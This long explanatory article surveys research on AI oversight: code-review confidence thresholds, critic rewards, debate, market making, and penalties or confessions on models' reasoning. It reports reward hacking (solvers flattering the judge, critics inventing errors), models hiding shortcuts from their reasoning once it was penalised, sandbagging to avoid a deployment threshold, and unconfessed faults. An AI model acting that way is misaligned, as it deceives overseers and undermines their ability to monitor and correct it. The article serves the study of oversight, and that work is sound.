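|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 2% |

When the penalty for a false alarm rises from 4 to 20, the reviewer stops mentioning findings in which it has between 36% and 70% confidence. If it has 100 findings at 50% confidence, and that confidence is accurate, it leaves out about 50 real bugs. The developer cannot tell whether the reviewer withheld findings or found nothing suspicious.

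Silence may still be the right choice for that developer. If a false alarm really costs 20, reporting all 100 findings would cost 100 to check and 1,000 in false alarms, and would save only 500. But the cost of a false alarm is hard to measure, because it includes the developer's loss of trust in later comments. Whoever writes the formula may also overlook some costs, such as the harm a security hole does to customers.

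A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs will also flag possible disastrous ones far too rarely. If a bug would cost 1,000, the reviewer should comment even when it is only about 0.5% confident, which means roughly 199 false alarms for every real bug. The 200 checks and 199 false alarms would cost 996, slightly less than the bug, but few developers would read that many comments. OpenAI lets developers instruct the reviewer to report anything from only the most critical problems to as many findings as possible.

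### What a clean review is worth

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Authors altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

These figures suggest that many of the comments were useful, but they give little information about the bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer made no comment on the other 64% of Codex's changes, some of which may have contained bugs. Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many known bugs the reviewer could find. But an earlier AI reviewer had reported those bugs before people confirmed them, so the test left out any bugs the earlier reviewer had missed.

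The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer might overlook the model's typical mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues consider 46% and 53% close enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on AI-written code. But in the test with known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's code. The reviewer may have overlooked such typical mistakes, or the bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find.

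Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They report that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix. This would be better evidence than the response to comments, but they give no figures. Some proposals would make the danger worse. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should step in only when an AI agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. If the agent comments only when it is more than 70% confident, a change with a 69% chance of a bug could go through without anyone looking at it.

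For training coding models, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite setting. They accept over-sensitive checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, since a false alarm takes up no developer's time. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in everyday use often has to infer what the developer intended. However, a model may learn to write overly cautious code to satisfy over-sensitive checks. OpenAI therefore trains the everyday reviewer separately. With this separation, the penalty for false alarms makes the reviews that developers read more optimistic, but not necessarily the signal that trains the coding model.

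### How the reward changes what a critic reports

A critic's training reward also sets a confidence threshold, even if nobody writes one down. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, had one small model answer school mathematics problems, a critic comment on each answer, and the first model revise it. They tried three rewards for the critic:

| Reward | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled | Wrong answer kept |
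|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but did not get much better at correcting wrong answers. The third reward made it too aggressive, so it corrected more wrong answers but did little to reduce how often right answers became wrong.

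A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an objection corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 60% of right ones, and answers stay the same when the critic doesn't object. Under the first two rewards, the critic gains by objecting only if it is more than 67% sure that the answer is wrong, because 0.3p must exceed 0.6(1 − p). Under the third, the penalty for spoiling an answer is only 0.2, so the threshold falls to 29%.

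Xi and colleagues then rewarded the critic for judging correctly whether the original answer was right, and only later added the reward for the final answer. On a set of harder problems, the critic judged correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a critic that had only imitated example critiques. The share of correct answers after revision rose from 44.2% to 48.6%. This method needs problems with known answers, which are scarce for open-ended work.

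Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, found that a critic trained mostly on wrong solutions tended to call every solution wrong. If 80% of the training examples are wrong, a critic that always objects is right 80% of the time without reading them. Balancing right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which critiqued its own reasoning, began with the opposite fault. It accepted 98.8% of correct answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. A reward for accurate critiques raised the share of faulty reasoning steps it caught from 31.6% to 57.3%. The paper's combined scores imply that the share of sound steps it accepted fell from about 87% to about 82%.

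A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. The model could earn the full reward on a proof that deserved 0.5 by giving that score and citing an error that did not exist.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to rate whether the cited errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that rating. The second model's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But because the same ratings helped set the reward, the critic may partly have learned to write critiques that this model rates highly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead compares the errors a critic claims with experts' notes, and counts those the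 critic invented.

Critics may also find ways to earn rewards for thoroughness without being more useful. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards code reviews for covering the items on a checklist, and penalizes length because a longer review is likely to cover more items.

A critic can raise fewer false alarms without missing more faults if its reward measures both. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied models that repair code rather than comment on it, so an unnecessary edit counts as a false alarm. They trained a small model only on faulty programs and rewarded it when the repaired program passed its tests. The share of correct programs it left unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3%. When they also rewarded it for fixing the known faults with few unnecessary edits, that share was 48.0%, and its repairs passed the tests about as often as before (55.3% against 55.1%). An existing method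 that trains a second model to shrink the edits also left more of the correct programs unchanged, but only 38.1% of its repairs passed.

### Hidden doubts and ignored warnings

How much a quiet setting hides is easiest to see when the reviewer and the code stay the same and only the instructions change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. They gave AI reviewers either a standard instruction to report only important findings or one that encouraged them to be comprehensive. These are the averages for bugs that people found before and after accepting the change:

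| Reviewer | Bugs found, standard | Bugs found, comprehensive | Comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 60.2% | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | 62.7% | 3.1 → 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 64.1% | 2.8 → 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 71.2% | 6.3 → 10.0 |

The figures count a bug as found only if it was among the reviewer's top five comments. The first three models scored about five points lower with the standard instruction than with the comprehensive one. The reviewer may have suspected some of the missed bugs and left them out, but the comprehensive instruction also encouraged it to look harder, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. Claude Opus 5 already listed about six findings, and asking it for more did not help.

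In most of the remaining misses, the reviewer was probably unable to identify the bug. Across six leading models, it opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted faulty code because the author's notes described what the code was supposed to do.

Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the extra comments were wrong. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to measure this. When GPT-5.2 reviewed each change once, it found 27.0% of the bugs and made about five useful comments for every useless one. When told to look again for missed bugs, it found 32.8% but made only about two useful comments for every useless one. The smaller GPT-5-mini made more useless comments than useful ones after the second look.

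Developers reject many comments from AI code reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 public projects up to September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the 31,073 comments they answered and accepted 36.4%. They did not reply to about 300,000 others. They may have ignored those comments or fixed the code without replying, so the rejection rate across all comments could be higher or lower.

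Even valid comments can distract people from more serious problems. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save time. This supports OpenAI's argument that a noisy reviewer can be worse than its catch rate suggests.

Ranking findings may avoid some of this conflict. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 89% of the bugs that reviewers found were in their top three comments. They recommend asking for more findings and sorting them by severity. A developer can then read only the first few for a minor change, or all of them for a payment system. The weaker suspicions stay on record, though a reviewer can still rank a disastrous bug near the bottom. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports the false-alarm rate beside every catch rate, so readers can see how many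 more false alarms come with a higher catch rate.

Recent AI reviewers comment more than earlier ones. Between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, the average number of comments on the same code changes rose from 2.3 to 6.3, and the share of known bugs found rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. As with the switch between essay judges, a team that measured code quality by the number of comments would have seen an apparent decline that came from the change of reviewer, not from the code.

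## Debate, in which one side is rewarded for objecting

OpenAI's code reviewer reports a suspected bug only if its confidence is high enough to justify risking a false alarm. Debate gives an AI model the opposite incentive, because it rewards the model for getting another model's answer rejected. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models argue for opposing answers in short, alternating statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and whatever one model gains, the other loses.

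The judge doesn't need to know the answer. OpenAI explains that if the full reasoning is too long to show a person, the models can narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler facts until they reach one the judge can check. For example, if one side claims that a 300-page contract contains no penalty clause, the other only has to point to the clause on page 212.

Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only simple steps could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes finding who can force a win in many board games. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof. In a small experiment, they also found that a program recognising handwritten digits from six pixels improved from 59.4% to 88.9% accuracy when two opponents competed to convince it.

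Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, the judge may ask it questions, and nobody is rewarded for objecting. The comparison shows what a rewarded opponent adds, much as allowing short selling shows how pessimists affect a share price.

Unlike a short seller, who eventually loses money when wrong, a debater wins by persuading the judge, even with a false argument. Short sellers also choose their targets, while a debater may have to attack an answer it believes is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended what they already believed, although their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality. Assigning sides may therefore make judges more likely to reach the correct answer when the models believe it, and less likely when they don't.

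### Judges who could not see the evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the arguing models could read. The models could quote from the story, and software checked that each quotation was genuine. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the consultant argued for each of them equally often. These are the shares of questions that judges answered correctly:

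| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate. When they made the consultants more persuasive, accuracy fell.

The table does not show how often judges accepted a consultant's wrong answer. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in the earlier consultancy tests believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that figure goes with the 54% in the table, the share of right answers the judge accepted (a) and the share of wrong answers it accepted (w) follow from

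(a + w) / 2 = 0.90 and (a + 1 − w) / 2 = 0.54,

which gives a = 94% and w = 86%. In debate, the wrong answer won only 24% of the time. The estimate for consultancy is rough, but it suggests that the judge believed nearly anything it heard from one side.

A gullible judge makes debate look good by comparison. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) therefore used a judge trained to be well calibrated. It also trained the debaters to win. According to Michael, debate was still the only method in which models that were better at arguing made the judge significantly more accurate.

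*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an experiment on consultancy in which human judges made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring that evidence back to the judge's attention.

### Judges who could see everything

Debate helps less when no information is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than with no help. When only the debaters could read the article in question, debate helped, but not as much as letting the judge read it.

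Kenton and his co-authors also point out that consultancy is a weak baseline for judging debate when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems mostly defend answers they chose themselves. When the consultant could choose, judges were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse if the answer was right and much better if it was wrong.

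Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured both kinds of error. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker one judged the solution. In consultancy, the strong model then defended its solution. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so nobody had to argue for a side they did not choose. The pairs of figures below are wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, as percentages of all verdicts:

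| Arguing model and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 and 10.8 | 18.3 and 0.8 | 8.3 and 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 16.0 and 21.0 | 27.7 and 2.5 | 18.5 and 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 and 4.7 | 16.0 and 3.5 | 8.7 and 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 and 3.7 | 13.5 and 4.6 | 13.5 and 3.4 |

The judge's overestimate is the first figure minus the second. Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points too pessimistic with the answer alone, 25 points too optimistic after hearing the consultant, and about 18 points too optimistic after a debate. Gemini 3 Flash was 2.5 points too optimistic with the answer alone, 17.5 with a consultant, and 8.3 with a debate. For these two judges, debate reduced the total number of errors but left the signal more optimistic than with the answer alone, because in almost all the remaining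 errors the judge accepted a wrong answer.

The Qwen model solves about 74% of such problems alone. Its judge accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers after consultancy and a third after debate. Adding a second consultant did not produce a similar improvement, so the gain from debate does not come simply from giving the judge more to read. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

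Debate made no difference for the gpt-oss models or for a fifth, weaker pair. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their judges often repeated what the critic said instead of checking it. In one case the critic correctly pointed out that a program would fail if the input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

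A stronger judge also gains less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model as strong as the debaters, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The stronger judge was better at spotting errors by itself, but its score after a debate was almost the same as the original judge's. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also roughly halved the lead, to 7.3 points. The smaller gain for strong judges is a weaker objection to debate if, as its supporters expect, future systems are much more capable than the people who oversee them.

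### People as judges

Two newer studies tested people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a change well within chance. The people who read debates started below 50%, so some of their improvement may be chance, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

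Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, lone dissenters with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one (26% against 18%). Panels of different models showed the reverse. When a lone dissenter gave up the right answer, the discussion removed a correct objection that the debate had produced.

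Everyday use of a chatbot is closer to consultancy than to debate, since people hear from one model with no opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models arguing for a falsehood were as persuasive as those arguing for the truth when people were initially unsure. People who were already confident of the truth resisted falsehoods better.

### What happens when debaters are trained

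All but one of these experiments used models without debate training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a fixed, weaker AI judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge gave eight verdicts on it, and the model's reward was the fraction that accepted it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining fraction. If six verdicts accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training relied only on the judge's verdicts to measure correctness, but the researchers knew the true answers and could track the judge's errors.

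Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments that imitated the judge, such as one saying the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is much clearer evidence of drift than Wen and colleagues' two measurements of human approval, because the gap between approval and accuracy widened over many training steps.

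With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. For a developer without true answers, avoiding the later fall matters more than the two extra points, since nothing in the judge's scores would reveal when to stop training. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in preference labelling, did not help. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline.

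It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained too. Kenton and his co-authors think so, because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that an untrained critic was enough. The group imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge scored highest. On ten programming problems, this lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solution, but raised it when a critic commented first. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no significant difference. But choosing among 10 or 20 attempts puts far less pressure on a judge than full training does, and Arcadia's main tests covered only 28 problems.

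### Winning with a false objection

A critic rewarded for every rejection will also object to good work. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but it gradually stopped doing so because objecting earned it more reward. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, which left the judge far too pessimistic.

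A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the judge was weakened so that it could write only about 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

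False objections may do less damage in training than in decisions about which systems to release. In one test, a critic told to mislead the weakened judge often succeeded, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. This is probably because an objection that hurts all solutions equally cancels out, as shared leniency does in preference labels. Kenton and colleagues also cite a study by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. Using the same verdicts to decide which systems to release would mean rejecting many good ones.

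The apparent remedy is to reward the critic for accuracy, which requires known answers. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was, the critic made little progress. The same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge.

### Flaws that nobody can point to

A debater can also hide an error where its opponent cannot find it. Suppose the debater claims that a huge number is prime, splits the possible factors into 100 ranges, and says that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, so at least one of the 100 claims must be false. But no known method can find the factor quickly, so the opponent knows the argument is wrong but cannot show the judge which claim is false.

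*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent should estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to name the false one. If one claim in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, the opponent gives each a 99% chance. Each estimate looks favourable, but if the claims were independent, the chance that all 100 hold would be only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

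The opponent can therefore doubt the whole argument without identifying the flaw. If the first debater defends one of the claims by splitting it up and hiding an error in the same way, the opponent's estimate is off by at most 1 in 10,000. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it does not show that current models can estimate such chances well, or that a human judge would know how to interpret them.

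### Safety via market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, has no fixed sides. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, then tries to say something that moves the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. The prediction is like a market price, and the adversary is like a trader who profits by showing that the price is wrong.

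For example, the first model may predict that a person will end up 80% sure that a program is safe. The adversary shows the person a test that the program fails, and their confidence drops to 10%. After training on such cases, the first model would predict 10% from the start. If the test was faulty, the adversary could earn its next reward by pointing that out, which would raise the person's confidence again. Ideally, the prediction settles at a confidence level that no further argument would change.

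The adversary therefore gains by correcting pessimism as well as optimism, whereas the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debates gains only from rejections. But the rewards still depend on the person's final opinion. If a false argument convinces people and no reply changes their minds, the first model learns to predict the false belief.

Nobody seems to have trained models with Hubinger's full procedure. Holmes's 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that existing models could play the roles, but it did not include the training, and Holmes says it falls short of evaluating the proposal. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) uses a related scheme in which language models trade on the probability that an answer is true, adding evidence until the price settles. That price reflects the models' collective belief, so even an accurate price would not show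 whether a person hearing an adversary's arguments would end up believing the truth.

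## Penalties and rewards for models that admit faults

In debate, a second model looks for faults in the first model's work, but the first model's own account can also reveal them. Leading models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and it sometimes mentions a shortcut that the answer leaves out. A developer can also ask the model afterwards whether it followed its instructions. These accounts can mislead, as they did the AI judges that accepted agents' claims of success, but an accurate one may reveal a fault that would take a reviewer hours to find. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that as the company scaled up training, AI agents found ways to cheat that were more complex and harder to detect.

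Training can make it costly, free or profitable for a model to admit a fault. ("Admit" here means only that the model's text states the fault.)

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

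Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number grew in line with the signs of hacking:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but in fewer or vaguer words. An overseer who relied on those words would have concluded that hacking had more than halved, when it had probably grown by about a quarter.

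In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, since models can get better at finding shortcuts during any training run.

An example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning can look better when the work does not. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt, which often fails, earns 0.4 on average. The grader deducts 0.8 whenever it notices a shortcut. It notices 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the others. The average rewards are then

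- 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 for a shortcut that the model mentions
- 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84 for one that it does not.

Training favours whatever earns the most, which here is taking a shortcut without mentioning it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces the attempts that happened not to mention the shortcut. If the model always mentioned its shortcuts, the same penalty would work as planned, since an honest attempt earns more than 0.28.

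Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. Once that text affects the reward, it becomes worse evidence of what the model is doing, much as employers' private ratings of freelancers rose when those ratings began to count. A developer who doesn't penalise the reasoning gives up one way to discourage shortcuts so that it can keep using the reasoning to detect them.

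### Similar accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same mistake at Anthropic. The reward function had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier, separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples.

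Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks a check of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. With 8% of samples affected, the chance of drawing 100 unaffected ones would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in some samples and seeing whether the reward changes.

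It is unclear how much these accidents changed the models. One of the Redwood researchers guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but mostly because they do not strongly distinguish between reasoning and answering, rather than because of the accidents. A reward for good-looking answers may therefore also shape the reasoning. If so, hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect it.

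OpenAI later found that it too had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this conclusion. The reviewer was about 80% less concerned about the accident than they would have been without OpenAI's evidence.

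Training can also make a model's reasoning misleading even when no penalty targets shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models, some of which included a common penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The models trained with this penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

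### A separate report that cannot hurt the model's score

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the opposite design. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, the developer can ask it for a second text, called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

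A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses none of that reward by admitting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time, on different examples from those used for ordinary answers.

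The earlier example can be extended to compare the designs. Suppose the grader of confessions accepts an accurate report 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time:

| What the grader scores | Honest attempt | Shortcut, admitted | Shortcut, not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and reasoning together | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Answer only | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Confession only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

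Admitting the shortcut lowers the model's reward by 0.56 if the grader reads the reasoning, and has no effect if the grader sees only the answer. If a confession is graded separately, the admission is worth 0.40. But when the grader scores only the answer, the shortcut still earns more than an honest attempt, with or without a confession. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

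Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds of the offence. The method only requires the grader to accept honest confessions more often than false ones, and they do not assume that the grader is hard to fool. They expect honest confessions to be accepted more often because a specific admission, like an AI critic's specific complaint, is easy to check, and is easier to write than an elaborate lie.

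OpenAI tested this idea with a deliberately weak grader. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. The grader scored the answers higher as they became less accurate. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

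This is encouraging, because one signal drifted while the other improved under the same grader. But a wrong word count is easy to confirm once the model has admitted it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about faults that are hard to check even after someone has named them, such as a misleading argument about an unsettled scientific question.

### How many faults go unconfessed

In OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. In 1,000 cases, it would mean 44 unconfessed failures, which is 11% of the model's failures if it misbehaved 400 times, but 44% if it misbehaved only 100 times.

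*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives more detail. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. Five evaluations concerned hallucination, meaning invented information. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of those cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. It therefore left about

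2.9 / (39.2 + 2.9) ≈ 7%

of its hallucinations unconfessed. But it also confessed to hallucinations that had not happened in another 11% of cases. A reader who believed every confession would put the hallucination rate at 50.2%, when it was really 42.1%. (The published shares add up to only about 95%, so the exact rates may differ slightly.) On these tests, the confessions made the model look worse than it was. OpenAI considers most of the mistaken confessions harmless and puts them down to confusion.

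In their 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its reports were already mostly accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained model more often expressed uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved.

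The results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model was told that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and his co-authors call these cases borderline. An overseer would still want to know the reason, since deliberate mistakes call for a different response than ordinary ones.

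### Faults that the model does not recognise

OpenAI attributes almost all the unconfessed faults to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model did not recognise. A higher reward for admitting such faults would not help, just as better pay does not help a rater who cannot see an error. The grader may not catch them either. OpenAI's confession training does not use known answers, so it can cover ordinary tasks where nobody has labelled the faults. But if the model invents a reference that both it and the grader take to be real, a confession that reports no problem will still earn a high reward.

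*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested a different kind of self-report by asking models to predict their own behaviour from an abstract description of a situation. The models understated their harmful behaviour by 0.19 on average, and by 0.42 on one set of tests. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement, which fits the idea that models avoid incriminating statements about themselves. But those predictions still correlated only weakly with the models' actual behaviour, at 0.16, compared with 0.04 for direct questions.

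Unlike these models, a model writing a confession has a specific answer to inspect. It can also draw on the internal processing that produced the answer, including steps it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues think this may make its confessions more accurate, but they have not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's.

Direct questions can also produce false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied confessions of 14 implanted faults and found that their frequency varied greatly with the fault and the wording of the question. A control model with none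 of the faults still gave a specific and alarming confession, and the question largely determined its details. An overseer who counts confessions therefore also needs to question models known to lack the fault, to estimate how many confessions will be false.

### Using what models admit

Confessions and written reasoning can reveal different faults. Barak and colleagues point out that even when a model honestly answers a developer's questions, its reasoning may mention a problem nobody had thought to ask about. They also found that monitoring systems often did worse with confessions than with reasoning, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests were about what had influenced an answer, such as a hint, rather than whether the model had broken a rule, so they did not closely match what confessions report. Confessions still work, however, when a model writes no reasoning.

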